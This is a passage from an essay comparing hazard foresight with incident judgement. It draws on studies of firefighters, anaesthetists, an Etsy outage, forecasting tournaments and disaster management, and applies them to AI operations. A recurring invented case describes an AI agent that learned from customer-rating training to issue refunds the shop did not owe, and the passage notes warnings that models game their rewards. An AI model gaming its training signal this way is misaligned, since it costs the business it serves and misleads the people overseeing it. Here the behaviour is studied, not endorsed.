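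The same two conditions predict where responders will fail. Firefighters who know house fires well have had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves after damage to the heat shielding on its structural supports. The 1988 study included a fire at an oil pumping station that took nearly a week to contain, and the local crews had never faced one of that kind. The commanders recognised a familiar pattern at only 10 of the fire's 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents combined. They deliberated in groups and eventually brought in consultants. Novelty may not fully explain this, since they also had more time and several departments had to agree.

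Slowing down was sensible, but it depended on knowing that the fire was strange. An unfamiliar event that looks familiar is more dangerous, particularly if the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. The shop's responder could have been misled in a similar but milder way. If fewer customers had happened to complain that Tuesday afternoon, refunds would have dipped after he reversed the update, and he would have believed he had fixed the problem.

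### Fixation

Fixation is a failure to revise a diagnosis when new evidence contradicts it. The first diagnosis is often reasonable given what people know at the time, but people who fixate later overlook the contrary evidence or explain it away.

Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, analyse an experiment in which Rudolph put 39 doctors, all well advanced in their training as anaesthetists, into a realistic simulated operating room. Each took over the care of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. The oxygen in her blood began to fall. Asthma, a collapsed lung and several other causes were plausible, but there was evidence against every one of them except mucus partly blocking the breathing tube. Rudolph recorded what the doctors said and did, went through the video with them afterwards, and sorted them into four groups by how they had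 worked. The middle three columns are averages:

| How the doctors worked | Number of doctors | Diagnoses considered | Different treatment steps per diagnosis | Times they considered their favourite diagnosis | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Jumped between diagnoses | 17 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7 |

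The doctors who considered the most diagnoses all failed, even though the usual advice against fixation is to keep an open mind. They dropped each diagnosis before doing enough to rule it out. The successful doctors considered slightly fewer and took more steps on each, which gave them better evidence about whether it was right.

Morrison and colleagues built a mathematical model of diagnosis. In it, the more plausible a diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new evidence, which makes the diagnosis seem more plausible still. When the diagnosis is wrong, this loop causes the doctor to fixate on it. But the model also suggests that doctors need some of this stubbornness, or they would never keep a diagnosis in mind long enough to test it.

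These were trainees facing a single scenario, so the proportions may not carry over to experienced staff, but fixation also occurs outside this experiment. In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents*, 63% of those tested made fixation errors, and those who gathered more information during a simulated severe allergic reaction were more likely to diagnose it correctly. *No simple fix for fixation errors* calls these errors a well-recognised contributor to harm in real anaesthetic practice.

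Experience can even lead responders to the wrong diagnosis. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (2018) re-examined how five crews of licensed nuclear operators had handled simulated events that their written procedures did not fully cover. It found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Some operators also made mistakes by applying knowledge of their own plant to a simulated plant that worked differently. Five crews is a small sample, but engineers who move from ordinary software to AI systems are in a similar position, because much of what they know still applies and they have no indication of which parts don't.

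### An outage at Etsy

The nearest precedent for AI operations is the work of engineers who keep large websites running. Surfing Complexity's *dear researchers* (2026), an open letter from a practitioner, explains why that work is hard. Every minute of downtime costs money, the failure keeps changing while people investigate it, and nobody understands the whole system because each team knows only its own part.

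Allspaw's master's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (2015), reconstructed one outage at Etsy, an online marketplace. A 2020 blog summary with the same title gives the timeline. Just after one o'clock on 4 December 2014, during the Christmas shopping season, Etsy's homepage stopped showing customers their personalised selection and showed a generic list of popular items instead. Five infrastructure engineers and three product engineers worked on the problem, mostly through online chat.

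At 1:18 the team noticed that a request that filled the homepage's sidebar had become very slow. By 1:24 they were discussing whether a shop featured on the homepage was to blame. At 1:32 they traced the errors to requests for data on one particular shop, which had closed. Four minutes later someone discovered that a post on Etsy's own blog linked to that shop, and that the sidebar was displaying the post. The team dropped the featured-shop theory, took the post down and had the sidebar running again by 2:15, with the blog section switched off. The site stored normal answers for reuse but not error messages, so every visit to the homepage sent a fresh request for the closed shop.

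Allspaw identified four rules of thumb that the engineers used:

1. Look first at whatever changed most recently.
2. If no recent change fits, widen the search to anything that might have contributed.
3. To choose where to look, go with what comes most easily to mind, either because the symptoms resemble a past fault that was hard to diagnose or because they resemble something recent.
4. Before changing the software, rely on a colleague's review more than on automated tests.

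The third rule is an example of recognition, much like that of the fire commanders. The engineers also shared five hypotheses during the outage and, after each one, searched for evidence that would confirm or refute it, as the successful anaesthetists did. Most of their actions were meant to limit the damage, and they left full recovery for later.

The evidence is better than in the fire study in one respect, because Allspaw had chat transcripts, alerts, a record of which graphs people had looked at and the times of software changes, and used them to prompt the engineers' memories in interviews. But he studied only one outage, which ended well, and he was then a senior manager at Etsy, so some of the engineers may have been careful about what they told him.

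The first rule misled the responder in the refund case. It works when a bad change causes damage immediately, but an AI model that learned a bad behavior in training may show it only gradually. By the time anyone notices, responders will have a dozen newer changes to suspect.

No single engineer solved the Etsy outage either. At about 1:40 the team brought in somebody who worked on the blog, and together they decided to take down the post. Performance in an outage depends on fast, smooth coordination among many people, according to an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers. Emergency services have a standard structure for this, the Incident Command System. If coordination matters that much, some of what looks like an individual's good judgement comes from the organisation.

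### What makes experts abandon a diagnosis

Only 3 of the 156 decisions in the fire study were prompted by a mismatch between the situation and the expected pattern. In one case, a commander led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the heart of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have. He backed off, tried again, and noticed that the house was becoming very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the combination of heat, noise and the water's effect was unusual for a house fire.

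Precise expectations make such a mismatch easier to notice. At a plastics factory, another commander knew that if his hoses were reaching the heart of the fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. The refund responder expected refunds to fall but had not set a time by which they should, and he lost the afternoon.

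The kind of evidence also seems to matter. Jones and Endsley (2000), in *Overcoming representational errors in complex environments*, used a realistic air traffic control simulation to study which cues lead controllers to correct a wrong picture of the situation. Information that was bizarre, given what the controllers believed, had more effect than information that was irrelevant to it. They did not find that an unexpected event had more effect than the absence of an expected one. In the refund case, the bizarre evidence was the payments to customers the shop owed nothing, and it took a colleague to notice them.

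It may not be a coincidence that it was a colleague, since a newcomer hasn't spent two hours explaining away the facts that don't fit. David Woods and others reported in 1987 that a team or individual stuck on a wrong diagnosis usually needs somebody with a fresh view of the situation to correct it.

Reclassification therefore has two parts, and only one resembles hazard foresight. The other, noticing that a diagnosis has failed, depends on knowing how such events normally go, which people learn from incidents. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an anomaly as a mark of true expertise. The engineer who wrote the March memo might well have lacked this ability, since she may never have seen how quickly refunds recover after a software repair.

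Finding the right category is closer to what she did in March. Kahneman and Klein describe doctors who realise that a case fits nothing they know and then deliberately search for the true diagnosis. These doctors must ask what mechanism could produce the facts, as someone foreseeing a hazard does, but they have evidence to narrow the answer and much less time. Whether the same people are good at both is unknown, because none of these studies also gave its participants a foresight task.

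Responders can sometimes manage without a category for the event. The commander in the burning house didn't need to know about the basement to get his crew out, and the shop could have stopped the agent's payments on Tuesday morning without knowing why it was making them. But somebody had to identify the fault to find out which other agents had it. The staff who treated the Danish patient in 2025 knew psychosis well, but they probably had no category for ChatGPT's role.

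## Are good forecasters also good at either task?

Forecasting is easier to measure than hazard foresight or incident judgement. In a forecasting tournament, hundreds or thousands of people assign probabilities to the same questions, and the organisers can rank them once the answers are known. Employers may therefore be tempted to hire the top scorers to foresee hazards and manage incidents as well.

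### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the engineer at the invented shop had said in March that there was a 30% chance of wrong refunds costing more than £50,000 by December. If they cost more than that, her score would be (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and otherwise it would be (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time always gets 0.25.

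The score rewards honest forecasts. If she believes the probability is p but reports q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. Exaggerating the danger to get her manager's attention would make her score worse on average, and so would playing it down.

However, the Brier score is bad at identifying people who take rare dangers seriously. If each danger in a set has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 5% will average 0.0475, and one who says 1% will average 0.0491. It would take nearly 500 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error, and nobody has 500 AI hazards with known outcomes.

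### How stable is forecasting skill?

The best-known evidence that some people are consistently better forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped to lead. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events, and the project called the top 2% "superforecasters". In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year, and that individuals' results correlated at about 0.65 from one year to the next. If the rankings were all luck, only about 2% would have stayed. But the project put superforecasters on teams together, so some of this consistency may have come from working with other strong forecasters.

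In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied what predicted forecasting accuracy among 743 participants. The more accurate forecasters tended to do better on reasoning tests, know more about politics and be more open-minded. They also spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often. Teamwork and some training in probability also improved accuracy.

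Open-mindedness should help a responder who is stuck on the wrong diagnosis, but spending longer on a question is less useful to a fire commander who has under a minute to choose a harness.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Good Judgment Project asked about events at most a year or so away. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, asked about dangers with no precedent. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October, just before ChatGPT's release, and brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, then argued about them in teams and could earn money for persuading others.

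The groups differed most on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them.

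The experts were not a typical sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Estimates of such remote dangers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, changing the question's format and examples cut the median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to about 1 in 15 million.

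Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score.

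The four AI results probably reflect one mistake, because anyone who expected slow progress would have got all four wrong. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that always predicts no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It can never predict a new hazard, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence of skill at foreseeing hazards.

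The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions that now have answers and their estimates of the long-term risk of extinction, so it is hard to use a short-term track record to decide whose warnings about AI to believe.

Experts have continued to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute wrote up the results, years earlier than the median expert expected, although this was only 5 problems out of 15.

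Someone can foresee a hazard and still misjudge when it will cause harm. Researchers warned in 2016 that models would game their rewards but gave no date, and a case of serious harm took about nine years to appear. A forecasting tournament would have given them no credit for the idea, and might have penalised them if they had guessed that the harm would come in five years.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on tournament-style questions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model on the ForecastBench benchmark, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A forecaster would get 0.081 by always giving the right answer a probability of about 72%. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presented a system that matched superforecasters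 on the same benchmark. By July 2026 several systems had done so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment, a company with a commercial interest in human superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. The objection is reasonable, and the institute acknowledges the problem. But the results are similar in contests run by the forecasting site Metaculus, where people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though people took the top four individual places.

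On a yes-or-no question, those points are 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave the correct answer. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind, which is equivalent to giving the correct answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the equivalent difference in probability was about 0.3%.

The bots also worked faster. Metaculus describes a spring 2026 contest in which professionals had three days per question and bots had 90 minutes. An incident responder could wait 90 minutes for a forecast, at least in a slow incident, but someone would first have to decide what to ask.

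Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers now need to learn how far this success extends to less traditional questions. The first on his list is the conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely one thing is if another happens. Foreseeing hazards constantly requires such forecasts. The shop's engineer wanted to know what would happen to refunds if the shop trained its agent on customer ratings, and she could not have learned this from a general forecast of refunds.

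If AI forecasters also turn out to be good at estimating the probability of hazards, a company could ask one about every hazard its staff think of, and would have little reason to hire people for their Brier scores. Forecasting contests don't show whether an AI system would have thought of the hazards itself, because the organisers supply the questions.

### Forecasting a pandemic that has already begun

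Forecasts about COVID-19 come closer to incident judgement, because people made them during the event with poor data. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. For each of four end-of-year figures, everyone gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

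| | Outcome | Experts' median | Median of the most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experts did better than the public on every question, but they were overconfident. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 and the public's 0.5. Only 36% of experts gave a range for UK deaths that included the true number.

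The experts had a much bigger advantage on infections than on deaths. News outlets reported the number of deaths every day, so anyone could extend the trend. Most infections went uncounted, so forecasters had to estimate how many the tests were missing. That resembles the second level of situation awareness, understanding what the facts mean, and it is probably where subject knowledge helps most in a live event.

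Other studies also found that experts had an advantage but still made large errors. In March 2020, British healthcare workers predicted the pandemic better than other people did but still underestimated it, according to *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes two studies, one of Germany and Poland and one of the United Kingdom, that compared groups of people with groups of mathematical models. People tended to predict cases better than the models did and deaths worse, even when the researchers counted only self-declared experts.

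Human judgement is most valuable before good models exist. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* draws on weekly surveys of American disease modellers, which began in mid-February 2020, when the country was testing few people and no large modelling effort had published results. AI incidents often start the same way, with a few strange logs and too little data to fit a model.

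None of this tests whether good forecasters make good decisions in a crisis. The people in the British survey did not have to decide whether to close schools or work out how to get ventilators. Deaths by December also depended partly on what governments did after April, so a forecaster who understood the disease perfectly could still have been wrong about the number.

### Thinking of the question

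In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner suggest that the people best at asking questions often aren't the best at answering them, though they admit this is a guess. They think good questions tend to come from people who are confident they understand the deep causes of events, whereas good forecasters tend to collect many views and doubt all of them. If they are right, a team that recruits by Brier score could turn away the people most likely to name a new hazard.

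A question's value can be measured. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most.

The shop's engineer could have used the same idea. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that training on ratings will cause serious losses. She proposes checking 100 refunds after the first round of training, and thinks there is a 25% chance that more than five will break the rules. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 80%, and if it doesn't, her estimate should fall to about 13%, so that the average weighted by probability is still 30%. On average, the check would change her estimate by 0.25 × 50 + 0.75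 × 16.7, or about 25 percentage points. Learning whether the shop will launch on time would barely change it.

This measures how informative a question is to people who already have the danger in mind. It doesn't measure the ability to think of the danger, and someone with an absurd belief could score well by proposing tests of it. A fairer test of hazard foresight would ask people to list the ways a new system might fail, seal the lists, and compare them with what later went wrong. Even then, the scores would depend on which failures happened to occur and who noticed them.

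### Updating on news

In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analyzed four years of data from the Good Judgment Project's tournament and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended to stick with their first answer or make occasional large changes. Good forecasters seem to resemble incident responders in how often they revise, but perhaps not in how much they change each time.

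Incident responders sometimes need to revise a probability by a large amount at once. Before anyone read the forty refunds, the shop's responder might have put the chance of a lookup bug at 95% and the chance of a fault learned in training at 5%. Suppose his colleague's finding was 100 times more likely under a training fault than under a lookup bug. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, multiplies the odds of 5 to 95 by 100, which raises the probability of a training fault to about 84%. If the responder had raised it only to 10%, he would have kept looking for the bug.

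A good forecaster might make that jump too. Small updates may work in tournaments because most news about an election or a border dispute doesn't change the odds much, but the same person might make a larger update after seeing forty refund records. If so, the difference comes from the setting rather than the person.

Two other differences are harder to dismiss. The first is that forecasters usually receive the list of possible answers along with the question, while a responder has to come up with the possible explanations. Bayes' rule only moves probability between explanations already on the list. If the responder had never heard of agents learning to please customers, he would have had no 5% prior to update.

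Responders can also act to get better evidence, for example by reversing an update to see whether refunds fall, and they can stop payments before they know the cause. The anaesthetists who solved the simulated breathing problem took more steps to test each diagnosis than those who failed. Forecasters in a tournament read, think and submit a number, but they cannot intervene in the events they are forecasting.

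### What a low correlation would mean

The tournaments and surveys described here did not put their forecasters in charge of an incident. Suppose a company gave 50 employees both a foresight test and an incident exercise, with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. Even if both measured the same ability, the expected correlation between scores would be only about 0.55, so many employees who scored near the top on one would score in the middle on the other.

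A reliability of 0.5 may be an overestimate. In the Good Judgment Project, participants' results from one year of forecasts correlated at only about 0.65 with their results from the next. A foresight test with a dozen questions, half of them still unresolved, would be less reliable.

Fifty people is also too few to distinguish a true correlation of 1 between the abilities from one of 0.6. In 95% of such studies, the observed correlation would fall between about 0.32 and 0.72 if the true correlation were 1, and between about 0.06 and 0.56 if it were 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.4 would fit either.

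A high correlation would also be ambiguous, because people who reason well tend to do better on most difficult tests. It would be clearer evidence if some employees practised both tasks and still repeatedly did very well on one and badly on the other, because random error is unlikely to produce the same pattern in the same person every time.

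## Does skill in planning for emergencies carry over to managing them?

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in the United States in 1963, thought that people too easily confuse planning for disasters with managing them. His *Research Based Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* argues that good planning does not automatically lead to good management because there is "only a partial correlation between the two processes". He gave no figure for the correlation, and his remark summarises about forty years of field research on how well organisations and communities coped, not tests of the same officials at both tasks.

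Planning also involves more than foreseeing hazards. *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (Quarantelli, 1994) lists eleven planning activities, and only one of them, thinking and communicating about future dangers, is close to foresight. The others include meetings, drills, mutual aid agreements and stockpiling equipment. Someone could do these very well for floods that other people had foreseen, so evidence about planners is only indirect evidence about people who foresee hazards.

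### Quarantelli's criteria

Quarantelli proposed ten criteria for good planning and ten for good management. Good planners care more about the process than the written plan. They prepare for needs many disasters share, and they rely on research instead of popular myths, such as the belief that crowds usually panic. Good managers mobilise people and equipment effectively, divide the tasks, keep information moving and, above all, coordinate everyone involved. Quarantelli compared planning to military strategy and managing to tactics, which depend on circumstances nobody can specify in advance.

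He also separated the problems a disaster causes from those the response causes. A flood creates a need for sandbags, for example, while the response to it involves many organisations that have never worked together. Researchers counted 346 organisations at a fire near Nanticoke, Canada, in 1990, and 68 fire departments came to another disaster. Planners can prepare for this because it happens in every disaster, but they can prepare for the disaster's own effects only up to a point. At the invented shop, almost any incident would raise the question of who may stop payments, but the question of why the agent was paying people the shop owed nothing was specific to the September incident.

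Skills learned in everyday emergencies can do harm in a disaster. Ambulance crews learn to get patients to hospital fast, but doing this after a mass-casualty event overcrowds emergency rooms. Firefighters learn to attack a fire at once, but some departments have turned minor accidents into major ones by doing so when they could not identify the chemicals involved.

Quarantelli also did not think that managing disasters makes someone good at planning for them. Officials generalise from the one or two disasters they have been through, and their reports afterwards often defend what their agency did. He thought some officials had learned very little from working through several disasters.

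Employers usually have to wait for a disaster to judge how well someone manages one, but they can judge much of a plan beforehand. A person can therefore build a reputation in emergency management on plans alone.

### When the plan doesn't fit

McEntire, Boudrot and colleagues recount in *Planning and Improvisation in Emergency Management* that New Orleans had a very detailed hurricane plan before Katrina, with sections on evacuation and shelter, but could not carry it out. In July 2004, thirteen months before Katrina, officials had also spent several days rehearsing for a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded the city. The failure fits the organisation explanation better than the skill explanation, because foresight was not the main problem and it is hard to blame individual managers' judgement when the city had not arranged enough drivers for its buses.

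BP had the opposite problem in 2010, when its Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. The company had planned to skim spilled oil off the surface and had not expected equipment to fail catastrophically deep underwater. Engineers had to improvise a way to seal the well, and oil flowed for nearly three months before they succeeded. A similar blowout had happened in the same gulf in 1979, when the Mexican well Ixtoc I leaked for more than nine months. Better foresight would probably have made the engineers' job much easier, however good they were at improvising.

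McEntire and colleagues also cite the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in Montana, which the organisational psychologist Karl Weick analysed in 1993, as a warning about sticking to plans and routine orders. A crew of firefighters parachuted in expecting a "ten o'clock fire", one they could control by ten the next morning. The fire crossed the gulch and came up the slope at them. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit the grass in front of him, lay down in the ashes and called the others to join him. This saved Dodge, but nobody joined him, and thirteen men died. The crew had treated it as a ten o'clock fire for too long, but Dodge's judgement was excellent, and his order would have saved them if they had understood it.

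The response to the September 11, 2001 attacks is a more hopeful example. New York's emergency operations centre, where agencies were supposed to coordinate, was at 7 World Trade Center. Staff evacuated it that morning, and the building collapsed in the late afternoon. Officials set up a makeshift centre in a police training facility and later moved to a pier on the Hudson River.

*Strength of a City*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, describes emergency work as continuing "uninterrupted" even though the 9/11 attack exceeded New York's worst-case plans. That seems too generous, because crews can keep working without anyone having the overall picture. McEntire and colleagues write that officials had no way of overseeing the response once they had lost their emergency operations centre, and the 9/11 Commission later criticised coordination between the police and fire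 departments.

Planning helped the city to improvise. It had already chosen the same pier for a September 12 exercise in which staff would have practised handing out medicine after a biological attack. In *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf call planning and preparedness the "backbone" of a response and say that creativity helps people to adapt it. Their 2003 article on the rebuilt centre gives part of the credit to relationships and roles that existed before the attack, which meant that staff still knew whom to call and who did what after the city lost its building.

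These cases show that a good plan doesn't guarantee a good response and that planning can help even when the plan is wrong. They can't show how often either happens, and people are more likely to write about improvisation when it works. McEntire and colleagues note that most research on planning relies on anecdotes or interviews with individual emergency managers, and they leave open how far planning ensures success. A better test would score many plans in advance and compare the responses to disasters of similar severity. The researchers would also need to record who wrote each plan and who led each response, or they would be comparing organisations rather than individuals.

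### The case for a general capability

If responders can use a pier set up for a biological attack after an attack with aircraft, the ability to handle emergencies may not depend much on the hazard. Borell (2014) argues for developing this general ability in *Manage everything or anything?*. No organisation can list every threat, let alone prepare separately for each. But earthquakes and hurricanes, for example, both leave people in need of shelter, food and medical care, so an organisation that can meet those needs is partly ready for disasters it hasn't imagined.

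Quarantelli agreed with much of this. He wanted planning to cover hazards in general, partly because the same kinds of warning persuade people to evacuate whether the danger is a cyclone or a chemical spill. *Crisis management revisited* ('t Hart and Sundelius, 2013) reports that governments have also moved toward planning for hazards in general.

But 't Hart and Sundelius put correct diagnosis first among the functions of crisis management, as a necessary condition for the rest, and a general capability helps least with diagnosis. Chlorine is heavier than air and collects in low places, so people escaping a leak should avoid low ground. Someone who knows how to organise an evacuation but doesn't know this could send them the wrong way. Similarly, the shop's responder could have handled the finance team, the customers and the handover to the next shift perfectly while still looking for a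 lookup bug.

Borell suggests how a general capability might extend to diagnosis. He uses a theory of learning in which people learn to notice a feature of a situation only after they have seen it vary. A responder whose alerts have nearly all come from bugs has hardly seen the cause vary, so an exercise could keep the refund figures the same and change the reason behind them. The argument is conceptual, and Borell doesn't test whether people who train this way perform better in real emergencies.

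### The Incident Command System

California's fire agencies developed the Incident Command System after the wildfires of 1970, when crews from different departments had struggled to work together. It divides a response into five functions:

- Command sets the objectives and takes responsibility for the whole response. The incident commander holds this role.
- Operations directs the people doing the work, such as crews digging a firebreak.
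- Planning tracks the situation, forecasts how it will develop and drafts the next action plan.
- Logistics provides food, radios, vehicles and other supplies.
- Finance and administration handles costs, contracts and claims.

Suppose a wildfire is moving towards a town. While the operations section runs the day shift, the planning section maps the fire, checks the weather forecast and estimates where the flames will be by midnight. It then drafts a plan for the night shift. The incident commander approves the plan, operations carries it out, and the planning section starts on the next one. A large wildfire often has a fire behaviour specialist whose main job is to predict how the fire will spread.

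The system therefore includes anticipation in incident management but gives it to people who aren't directing the crews. This division seems to exist because of workload, since nobody can direct forty crews and study tomorrow's wind at the same time. On a small incident, the commander may perform all five functions alone and hands them over only as the work grows. The workload reason would apply even if everyone were equally good at both tasks, so the division isn't strong evidence that they require different skills.

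The planning section's forecasts are also projection in Endsley's sense rather than hazard foresight. The standard structure has no separate post for asking whether the incident is a different kind of event than responders believe. The planning section could ask this, but it has little time to do so while drafting a new plan every twelve hours for the event everyone thinks they are facing.

Disaster sociologists have long doubted that command structures suit unfamiliar events. Russell Dynes argued in 1994 that many disaster plans copy a military model, which assumes that disasters cause social chaos and that central authority must restore order. Quarantelli considered it a misconception about disasters that centralised control produces coordination. In a 2006 study of American urban search and rescue teams, Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre concluded that the Incident Command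 System works best when the responders already form a community, the demands are routine for them, and few new groups or ways of working emerge. A new category of AI incident would probably fail to meet at least the condition that demands be routine.

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts found the system more flexible than that. In their 2001 study of a large Californian fire department, they reported that commanders could quickly expand, shrink or rearrange the structure and that crews could improvise within limits. The two studies can be reconciled, because a fire department whose members train together has the shared knowledge that Buck and colleagues thought the system needed.

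### What emergency managers need to be good at

Lists of professional skills differ depending on whether their writers were thinking of preparation or live events. In 2017 FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, published thirteen core competencies for emergency managers, including scientific and geographic literacy, community engagement, disaster risk management and leadership. Most are useful long before a disaster. *Safety at the Sharp End* (2008), a guide by Rhona Flin, Paul O'Connor and Margaret Crichton for people in high-risk jobs, lists seven skills that matter during the work itself: situation awareness, decision-making, communication, teamwork, leadership, managing stress and coping with fatigue.

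Leadership is on both lists, but FEMA's has no separate entry for stress or fatigue, so a skilled planner who stops thinking clearly after fourteen hours awake would still meet its requirements. However, the lists record what experts believe the work requires, and they cover different occupations. They don't show that people with the skills on one list tend to lack those on the other.

County emergency managers in the United States are a useful group to study because they identify local hazards and write plans in quiet times, and also help respond when a flood comes. Roberts and Wernstedt (2019) surveyed 316 of them to test whether they shared the decision biases that psychologists find in the general public. About two-thirds had worked for at least ten years, and three-quarters had seen a flood in their area in the past decade.

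In one question, managers chose between two flood plans for 100 houses. The first plan would certainly lose 75 houses. The second had a 75% chance of losing all 100 and a 25% chance of losing none, so the expected loss was the same. The wording affected the managers' choices despite their experience. When the question described houses destroyed, 89% chose the gamble, but only 42% did when it described the same outcomes as houses saved.

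Emergency managers also reacted differently to "1 out of every 10" and "a 0.1 probability". With the first wording, 68% were likely to activate a costly emergency plan, against 43% with the second. Roberts and Wernstedt treat this as difficulty with numbers, but the managers may have been responding to a difference in meaning. *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, by Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues, gives the full wording. One version predicted that 1 in 10 homes could be severely damaged, and the other gave a 0.1 probability "that homes could be severely damaged". A manager could reasonably take the first to mean about a hundred damaged homes out of a thousand, and the second to mean a 90% chance of no damage at all.

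The managers' weakness with forecasts may come more from a lack of practice than a lack of talent. Serious floods are rare in any one county, so managers get little of the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs. Many also make little use of available forecasts. Wernstedt and colleagues mention an earlier survey of 48 emergency managers in Oregon, in which only two used seasonal climate forecasts to decide whether to act before the flood season.

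About 70% of the managers said they would more strongly dislike failing to prepare for a flood that came than preparing for one that didn't, while 17% said the reverse. In this respect they differed from the public, since most earlier experiments found that people regret a harmful action more than a harmful failure to act. Nearly 27% of the managers asked to imagine that they had failed to prepare were extremely concerned about their job security, compared with 3% of those asked to imagine that they had prepared for a flood that never came.

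Roberts and Wernstedt attribute this caution to how the public assigns blame. People don't much mind if a county prepares for a flood that never comes, but they want an explanation if a flood comes and the county isn't ready. If Roberts and Wernstedt are right, the managers' caution comes largely from their job, as the organisation explanation would predict. An on-call responder whose company complains about every needless shutdown has the opposite incentive, and may wait too long to stop an AI agent even if they judge the danger as well as an emergency manager would.

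The managers answered these hypothetical questions when no flood was under way, so the questions test decisions made in preparation better than decisions made in a crisis. Wernstedt and colleagues point out a lack of field studies on how emergency managers handle uncertain information.

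## What did the COVID-19 reviews find about preparing and responding?

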